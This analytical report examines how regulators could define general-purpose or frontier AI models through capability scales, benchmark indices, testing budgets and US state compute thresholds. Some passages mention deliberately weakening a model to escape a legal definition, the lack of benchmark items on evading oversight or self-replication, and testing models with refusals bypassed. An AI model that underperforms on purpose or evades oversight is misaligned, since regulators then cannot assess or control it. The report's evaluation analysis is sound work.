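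The calibration is weakest where the pass mark is likely to be. A mark of 4.5 would correspond to questions that one person in 32,000 can solve, yet the study describes that level as "well above average". The scores in the study's classification exercise also came from ADeLe before any human calibration, so they do not measure how many people a model can beat.

A later attempt shows how far apart the scales may be. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took human results from tests such as PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, and asked five language models to estimate how the whole world population would do. They then calculated how much rarer success becomes with each extra level, which the original rule of thumb put at ten times.

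| Ability | Success becomes rarer per level by a factor of | From level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.2 | About 5,100 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 | About 32 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | About 5 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 4 |

If these estimates are roughly right, a pass mark of 4 sets a far higher human standard for attention than for comprehension. An average of the four scores would then combine numbers that are, in effect, on different scales.

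The estimates are uncertain, though. To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave the language models one group's success rate and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, while the group's own rate, unchanged, was off by 7. On TIMSS, a school test of mathematics and science, the models were off by 12 to 16 points, against about 13 with no adjustment. For countries such as Singapore and Finland, the models' estimates were only weakly related to how hard people found each question. The method is therefore too unreliable to set a worldwide legal standard, but it gives a reason to doubt that equal levels are equally difficult.

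### Where the line falls

Burden and colleagues applied the test to 15 language models, using the results that Zhou and colleagues had collected. The table gives the average ability of six of them and whether each would count as general-purpose at three possible pass marks. The two R1 students are models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

| Model | Average ability | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
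| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| R1 student, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| R1 student, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the 15 models, eight pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues favour 4.0 as an example, partly because it seems to match people's intuitions. They write that 4.0 includes models such as GPT-4o, which users and experts would consider general-purpose, but their table gives GPT-4o a score of 3.90, which is too low to pass.

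This slip matters because the intuition about GPT-4o is the main support for choosing 4.0. If GPT-4o has to qualify, the mark can't be higher than 3.90. A mark of 4.0 would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 380 times the compute in the Commission's criterion and can write, translate, program and answer questions on most subjects. It would be strange to call a distilled model with 14 billion parameters general but not Llama 3.1 405B.

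A better place for the line seems to be between 2.85 and 3.63, where no model scores. Any line in that gap would classify the same eight models as general-purpose. A line at 3.2, for example, would be at least a third of a level from the score of every one of the 15 models, so small measurement errors would rarely change a model's status. The gap could disappear once a regulator tested more models, and a wide gap doesn't by itself show where competence begins, but it is still a better reason for placing the line there than an intuition that conflicts with the table.

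A low score also may not show that a model is narrow. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model that Zhou and colleagues list with 175 billion parameters, scores only 0.90. OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions, and Zhou and colleagues found that models of this kind often repeat the question instead of answering it. Burden and colleagues would exclude models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, but would accept worked examples in place of written instructions. A tester would have to try such examples before concluding that a model without this training was narrow, particularly since another company could add the training cheaply.

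Burden and colleagues also plot ability against training compute, which could in principle have tested the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The axis labels run only from 10^19 to 10^22, however, even though the chart includes Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The chart shows ability rising with compute within a family of models, but a regulator can't use it to find the amount of compute at which models become general.

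### Averages and pass rules

The scores above are arithmetic means, in which strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. The study also tries two means that are less forgiving. For four abilities a, b, c and d:

- Arithmetic mean: (a + b + c + d) / 4
- Geometric mean: (a × b × c × d)^(1/4)
- Harmonic mean: 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 2. Its arithmetic mean is 4.25, its geometric mean 3.98 and its harmonic mean 3.64. With a pass mark of 4, the model would count as general-purpose only if the arithmetic mean were used.

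Real chatbots are rarely that uneven. GPT-4o's three means are 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84, and even o1's harmonic mean is only 0.14 below its arithmetic mean. Switching means doesn't reclassify any of the 15 models at a threshold of 3.5, 4.0 or 4.5, but raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.0 reclassifies four. Burden and colleagues conclude that the threshold matters more than the averaging method, and suggest the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest.

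That conclusion holds for the 15 models tested, but all of them are language models. The low scorers are old or small, and none is specialised. The legal definition is hardest to apply to models such as a music generator that can also talk, or a DNA model that accepts some English. Their abilities may be very uneven, so the choice of mean could decide whether they count as general. Before fixing a formula, a regulator would need to test specialised models that it is confident are narrow and check that they fail.

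Instead of averaging, a regulator could require a minimum score in each area. If a model has to pass in all four, one weak area is enough to exclude it. Burden and colleagues suggest three out of four as one possibility, because even the best models have blind spots. The difference is large for a borderline model. If it has an even chance of passing in each area, and the results are independent, its chances are:

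| Areas it must pass | Chance of counting as general-purpose |
|---|---|
| All four | 6% |
| At least three | 31% |
| At least two | 69% |

The rule also affects how easily a developer can escape the definition. If a model must pass in all four areas, the developer could escape by deliberately weakening it in one, for example by making it refuse arithmetic. If three passes are enough, the developer of a model that passes in all four would have to weaken it in two, which customers would be more likely to notice. But a model could then qualify with no ability in the fourth area. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring three passes and a lower minimum in the remaining area.

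### Later work on ADeLe

One test of the scales is whether they predict results on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from a question's ratings whether a language model would answer it correctly. Its predictions had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Even on familiar tasks, the predictions reached 0.85 for only five of the 15 language models, although Burden and colleagues say that ADeLe "routinely" reaches 0.85 or more. The figure for new benchmarks matters most to a regulator, which would have to replace questions as they leaked into training data, and it shows that the scales are a useful but imperfect guide to future results.

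*Nature* published the research in 2026. In a summary for Microsoft, the ADeLe Team reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure appears to be the AUROC in the team's charts (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama), which is not the same as predicting 88% of answers correctly.

The ratings have been more clearly useful for examining benchmarks. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with those they measure across a good range of difficulty. For nine of them, including the American law-school admission test, there was no overlap. MMLU-Pro's overlap was 17%. The same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. A regulator could see why the scores differ by rating the questions before choosing a benchmark.

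The team also found that the initial choice of abilities matters little for prediction, as long as a statistical model can pick out the useful ones. This gives only limited support to the four abilities in the EU study, because a predictor can ignore an irrelevant ability, but a legal test that averages four fixed scores always counts those four and no others.

Other researchers have begun to use the ratings for different purposes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends measurement from what models can do to what they tend to do, which could help with safety rules but is not relevant to whether a model is general. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it designed version 1.0, and has asked other researchers to help build newer versions. An extension to images and other modalities is planned but does not yet exist.

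No regulator appears to have used ADeLe to classify a model. The European Commission (2025) says that the collection containing ADeLe informed its July guidelines, but those guidelines rely on compute and output modality. In the supplement to their *Nature* article, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) cite the AI Act's definition and say that their ability profiles could be used to derive a measure of generality. The team's other 2026 writings also describe policymaking as a potential use.

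The OECD used a simpler method in June 2025, when it had experts assign ability levels to AI systems. The ADeLe Team considers test results more robust but accepts that the OECD's method may suit policymakers. Expert judgement is easier to dispute than a test score, but a panel could assess an image generator or a speech model today, without anyone first writing and rating thousands of new questions.

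## 2025 to 2026: saturated benchmarks and capability indices

The Joint Research Centre's October 2025 tests can identify the most capable models only while those models still get a fair number of questions wrong. Some were near that limit from the start. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that MMLU-Pro was almost saturated, and they chose level 5 of MATH because levels 1 to 4 probably were too. In February 2025, they had no such doubts about GPQA Diamond, the hard science test.

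### How quickly the tests aged

By September 2026, the top score on GPQA Diamond was close to the maximum. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, the highest published result at the time, according to the software company Vellum, which took its figures from OpenAI's announcement. GPT-4o, which the Centre used as an example of a reference model, had scored 43.9%.

Under the Centre's one-point rule, GPQA Diamond would be saturated only if each of the top three models got at most one of its 198 questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra missed about eight, so the test stays in use. But chance alone moves a score at that level by about 1.4 points in a single run, so a regulator could hardly tell a model at 96% from one at 94%.

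The result could change if the regulator lowered the assumed maximum score to allow for errors in the answer key. If seven of the 198 answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's score would be within a percentage point of that.

Harder tests outside the Centre's set have become outdated just as quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics, and ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles.

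| Test | Highest scores | Saturated under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (September 2026) | 96.0 for the best model | No, unless the maximum is lowered |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (September 2026) | 97.6, 87.8, 87.8 | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 (September 2026) | 99.9, 30.2, 7.8 | No |

The ARC-AGI-3 row shows a weakness in the rule. The test can no longer measure progress beyond GPT-6 Astra, but it passes because other models score poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only that July, scored 7.8. In the FrontierMath row, the two scores of 87.8 belong to successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, so the rule also needs to specify whether versions count separately. FrontierMath is also problematic as a legal test because OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to part of it.

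A model that solves 97.6% of research-level problems is unlikely to lose many points on the competition problems in MATH level 5. The Centre's weighted score could then rise only a little further. A model with perfect results on all four tests in the worked example would score 4.90, and o1-preview already scored 2.79 in that study.

Tests of agents are further from saturation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. But changing benchmarks also changes the scale, so a regulator that replaces GPQA Diamond with OSWorld has to calculate new weights and a new threshold, and it can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

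### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a solution. They give each model one number for its ability, C, and each benchmark one for its difficulty, D, on the same scale. A third number, α, is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as ability increases. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

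A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as ADeLe's, but Ho and colleagues infer a benchmark's difficulty from the models' final scores, so they don't need ratings of individual questions.

Turning the formula around gives the ability that a score p implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0. Model A has a score only on the old test, model B has scores on both, and model C has a score only on the new test.

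| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 90% | 25% | 2.2 |
| C | Not taken | 75% | 4.4 |

Model B scores 90% on the old test, so its ability is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. It scores only 25% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 1.1 units above B's ability, at 3.3. Model C's ability is 1.1 units above the new test's difficulty, at 4.4. The formula also predicts the missing results, about 99% for C on the old test and about 4% for A on the new one.

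The estimates for the new test and C depend on B's score on the old test. If B's true score were 95%, the estimates for B, the new test and C would all rise by about 0.75 units. Small errors shift the estimates most when scores are near the maximum, so a regulator needs many models tested on both benchmarks, ideally with scores near the middle of the range.

The real calculation used 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible, and used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The formula depends only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

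Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
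| Index points between scores of 20% and 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI would be better for a legal threshold near 145, because models just above and just below that level get clearly different ARC-AGI scores. WeirdML would be more useful for following progress over several years.

A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores, adjusted for guessing, are between 10% and 90%. GPT-6 Astra's results on GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 would not count toward the four. The index can therefore remain useful after any one benchmark is saturated, but it still needs a steady supply of harder ones.

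### The sixfold yearly estimate

The same scale gives the estimate that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues relate a model's ability to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. A developer can then reach the same C with less compute, F′:

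k × ln(F′) + b + Δb = k × ln(F) + b

F / F′ = e^(Δb / k)

To find k, the researchers compared models within three Llama families, whose members share the same methods and data, and got an average of 0.168. They then estimated b for the leading models, excluding distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. These values give e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9.

The estimate is very uncertain because k differs so much between the families:

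| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute | Time for 10^25 FLOP to fall to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 1.5 years |

Statistical error widens the range to between 1- and 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, which they cannot confirm with their data. The sixfold figure is therefore too uncertain to write into law as a yearly adjustment.

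Better methods and data would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed the same. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so a regulator that tracked only compute would miss roughly half of that progress.

### Index values and the legal line

Epoch AI published the values below from data it accessed on 1 September 2026. Each range has a 90% probability of containing the AI model's true value, according to the statistical model. The compute figures are the estimates from earlier sections.

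| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Not published | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 to 4.1 × 10^24 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
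| o1 | Not published | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | Not published | 150.0 | Fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not published | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores almost 11 points higher on the index than Llama 3.1 405B, with about a tenth of the compute. The index combines many results from different testers, so one faulty run affects a score less than it affected R1's in the Centre's study.

The two methods give different results for Llama 3.1 405B. The Centre's weighted score puts it well below GPT-4o, but the index puts it 0.2 points above the May 2024 version. OpenAI also released versions of GPT-4o in August and November 2024, with index values of 129.1 and 129.4. If either were the reference model, Llama 3.1 405B would fall just short. All these gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty, so the index can't establish whether Llama 3.1 405B matches the reference model. A law would have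 to specify the exact version of its reference model and what happens when two models are too close to separate.

Reference models also age quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted little more than three months. Since September 2024 the highest value has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models that did not use extended reasoning. At the faster rate, a threshold reviewed every six months would fall seven points further behind the leaders between reviews, slightly more than the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

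Claude Fable 5 had the highest value in the August data, but newer models have since appeared. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168.8 in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165.2 to 175.0. This forecast extends a straight line, so a regulator would need actual results before moving a threshold.

A regulator could also use the index to decide when to hold an early review. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. However, their method gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations without acceleration, so a signal would justify a review but not an automatic change in the law.

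### What an index can't settle

The order of models on the index is more reliable than the distances between them. With the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose, a rise from 50% to 75% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 90% to 96.4%. A slightly different curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances. This hardly matters for a rule that covers every model at or above a reference model, but it matters much more for one that covers every model within ten points of the leader.

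Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The index's benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so the developer of a model that is strong in vision could fairly complain that the index undervalues it.

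Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index includes tests that the general index lacks, and a model can have a cybersecurity value without a general one. This makes the cybersecurity index more useful for finding a specialised hacking model, although somebody still has to run the tests.

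Small models tend to have the least certain values. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a programming model with half a billion parameters, has a range of 63.1 to 99.4, while the range for Claude Opus 5 spans only about six points. The smallest models are far too weak to matter for the EU's heaviest duties, but some more capable models also have uncertain values. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a value of 136.8 and a range of 127.5 to 139.4. If the threshold were 135, the model's central value would be above it and the lower end of its range well below. A compute threshold is most likely to miss models like this, so a regulator would have to pay for more tests of them.

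A model's value can change even if nobody tests it again, because Epoch AI recalculates all the values together whenever new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro's value was once 153.99 but had fallen to 153.06 in the September 2026 data. A company should not gain or lose legal duties because somebody tested a different model. A regulator could prevent this by freezing each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the next review. Developers could then calculate their own models' values from the published numbers.

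The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI limits this bias by running its own tests and using independent rankings. It cannot fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. A legal index would need a fixed list of tests, all run by the regulator or under its rules.

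Other organisations use different scales. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 53 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), although Astra leads by almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, reports that Anthropic has built its own version of Epoch AI's index. A threshold therefore has to specify the index and its version as well as the score.

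### How the testing budget changes scores

Before a regulator can compare models, it has to decide how much compute each one can use during a test. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave leading models token budgets that ranged from small to very large.

| Test | Change in budget per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million tokens | Performance up by about 25% |
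| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance up by about 22% |
| Cybersecurity, longest tasks solved reliably | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| HealthBench, a medical test | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

The hours in the cybersecurity row are AISI's estimates of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that current frontier models complete 80% of the time. About 8% of AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve.

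When token budgets are small, models run out first on the longest tasks. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. An expert needs roughly 20 hours to break into one of its simulated computer networks. No model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a failure at 5 million would have shown only that the budget was too small.

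Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the rate of progress in cybersecurity was about 60% higher with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A low token limit could make a new model look no better than an old reference model, even if both took the same test. More computation helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running a program. This may explain why the medical test showed no gain.

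Large token budgets conflict with the Centre's suggestion that a benchmark should cost no more than about $1,000 to run. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, with a 90% discount for text the model has recently read. Fifty tasks at 50 million tokens each would cost between $2,500, if every token got the discount, and $125,000, if the model wrote every token. At these prices, a regulator could afford long runs only for the most plausible candidates.

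For the long runs, the law or its technical rules would have to fix:

- the maximum number of tokens per task, including the model's private reasoning
- the number of attempts, and whether one success is enough or the regulator takes an average
- the tools, the instructions and any time limit
- the exact versions of the tested model and the reference model, with the same budget for both
- what happens if scores are still rising when the budget runs out

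The last item matters because a score that is still rising with the budget shows only the minimum a model can do. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. Until such a figure exists, a regulator could test at two budgets and increase the larger one whenever the model does much better with it than with the smaller one.

### What common benchmarks miss

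The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, names four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models have to assess. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well six common benchmarks cover these risks.

Their collection contained 194,955 questions from MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and four other tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with the abilities and tendencies in the code that the question could help measure. On a sample of 597 questions, the labels for abilities agreed well with those of human experts (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The researchers then decided which labels were relevant to each risk.

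| Risk in the code | Relevant questions | Share of the total | Questions on the central abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight or self-replication |

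The 88.2% figure is misleading because most of those questions test factual knowledge or social bias. Gemini often labelled a factual question as a test of hallucination because a model could answer it wrongly. Most of the questions relevant to loss of control test knowledge of ethical theories, which a dangerous model could also have.

Coverage of images and sound is just as limited. The researchers counted 9,502 questions as testing the ability to process several modalities, but most only describe a picture or diagram in words, so a text-only model could answer them.

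The totals also need some caution. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, whereas Ho and colleagues give about 16,000. The larger number probably includes practice material distributed with the test. If so, MMLU has too much weight in the percentages, but the zeros are unaffected.

The zeros also don't show that there are no tests of these dangers. The researchers left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although their own survey lists it among the tests OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their evidence strongly supports the narrower point that a high score on popular general benchmarks is almost no guide to the most serious risks.

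### Tests for coverage and tests for danger

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, reviews tests designed for those risks. This study for the Joint Research Centre finds that their quality varies by field:

- **Cyber offence:** The tests are fairly mature. Meta's CyberSecEval, for example, covers both attacks by a model and a model's own vulnerability to hidden instructions.
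- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** Several groups are developing tests of whether models could help someone make a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation:** Tests are at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to persuade another to hand over money.
- **Loss of control:** Tests are also at an early stage, and researchers partly rely on how long a task a model can complete by itself.

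A survey that Vanschoren cites found 144 sets of safety tests. Many of them each cover only one narrow problem, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He concludes that the field needs common standards and much wider coverage.

Vanschoren proposes classifying models by both their general capabilities and their demonstrated tendency to cause harm. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap tests covering capability, manipulation and loss of control. A model that raised concerns could then undergo detailed safety tests even if its capability score was low. This would help find models that trail the leaders in general ability but are unusually good at planning cyberattacks.

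His wording leaves open whether a harmful tendency alone would be enough to classify a model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act it probably would not be enough, although safety results could help the Commission show that a model's impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models.

The tests also need different designs, depending on whether they decide which models the law covers or how dangerous a covered model is:

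| | Deciding coverage | Assessing danger |
|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | General ability, or ability in a field the law names | Ability to cause a specific harm, and the strength of the safeguards |
| **Comparison** | A reference model or a fixed pass mark | The level at which serious harm becomes plausible |
| **Models tested** | Every plausible candidate, so tests must be cheap | Fewer models, in more depth |
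| **Testing budget** | The same for all models | As much as a determined attacker could afford |
| **Questions** | Mostly public, so that developers can test themselves | Partly secret, to prevent leaks and misuse |

AI Luminate, from the industry group MLCommons, measures how well models resist requests for dangerous or illegal help in 12 areas, and many fail more than 10% of the time. If a law used that rate to decide which models it covers, a developer could avoid the law by training its model to refuse more requests. The model would still have its dangerous knowledge, and anyone who could download and retrain it might remove the refusals. A regulator deciding whether the law covers a model should therefore test it with its refusals switched off or bypassed. The regulator can test the refusals separately when it decides whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

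## September 2025 to December 2026: US state laws and developers' disclosures

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and none uses a benchmark in the definition. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below that threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier.

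### The three definitions

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad dataset, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate (2026) copied both definitions almost word for word into its amended RAISE Act.

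Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly has the same three conditions for a foundation model, and the law firm DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same compute threshold. Illinois is also the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

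| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| **Large developer** | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| **Benchmark in the definition** | None | None | None |
| **Distinctive feature** | Yearly review of the definitions | Exemption for university research | Yearly independent audit |

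The EU's AI Act defines generality by whether a model can competently perform many tasks, which a tester could check, whereas the state laws' definitions depend partly on what the developer designed the model to do. A weather model would fall outside all three laws even if it were trained with 10^27 operations, and a large chatbot would not. A video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is harder to classify, because the laws don't specify whether varied pictures count as "generality of output". California and New York require developers to publish a frontier model's output modalities and intended uses, but neither disclosure affects whether the law covers the model.

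These laws do address capability, but only for models already covered because of their training compute. A large developer in California or New York must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a frontier model has dangerous capabilities. The developer chooses the tests and the pass marks.

### Which training counts

The California and New York laws count compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, so the total can grow from version to version. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later continues the training with another 4 × 10^25. The total is then 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold of 10^26, so the updated model is a frontier model. A better model that the company trains from scratch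 with 9 × 10^25 operations would be below the threshold.

A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A start-up that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune another company's frontier model therefore probably doesn't qualify.

New York's original act went further, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute to train, and models distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. The clause had applied to developers that spent at least $5 million on distillation, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

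That minimum would have made the clause nearly useless against cheap distillation. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers took at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations, or about $10,000. R1 was also far too small to count as a frontier model, so the clause would not have covered its students anyway. But without a minimum, the clause could have covered a hobbyist who fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot.

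### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must recommend whether to update "frontier model" so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development. The department can't change the definition, so any new threshold or benchmark would need another act of the Legislature.

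The department has to consider:

- thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and governments
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is
- whether outsiders can verify the result

Compute does well on early notice and simplicity. For released models, benchmark results are easier to verify, because outsiders can repeat a public test but mostly have to trust a developer's compute figures. The list doesn't mention how closely a measure tracks ability, but the purpose of the review requires a measure that tracks it closely, since a definition that missed the most advanced models would fail to identify the frontier.

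A federal definition could complicate the review. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a federal executive order that creates a voluntary regime for frontier models but leaves the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. California's department would have to consider a federal threshold, and SB 53 requires it to align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as the act's purposes allow.

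Two policy reports from autumn 2026 support the general approach of these laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The same reasoning counts against leaving a fixed number in a statute for long. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes deciding which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years. It also recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, which the state would need for any benchmark rule.

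The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November 2026 include baseline safety standards for all AI developers, not only frontier companies, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Standards that apply to every developer need no threshold, but they have to be light enough for a two-person start-up to meet.

### What pretraining loss measures

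On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should use this measure, which falls between compute and benchmarks, to compare models and set shared safety standards.

Pretraining loss is a language model's −log p for the correct next token, averaged over text that the model did not see in its first long training run. Perplexity expresses the same result in another form:

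perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.47, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, or a perplexity of 2.14.

Loss has some advantages for a regulator. It reflects improvements in data and algorithms that an operation count does not capture, and it has no set of questions on which models can reach a perfect score. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, earlier than they can run most benchmarks.

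OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Before that change, loss had been a poor guide to OpenAI's progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's test sample is small.

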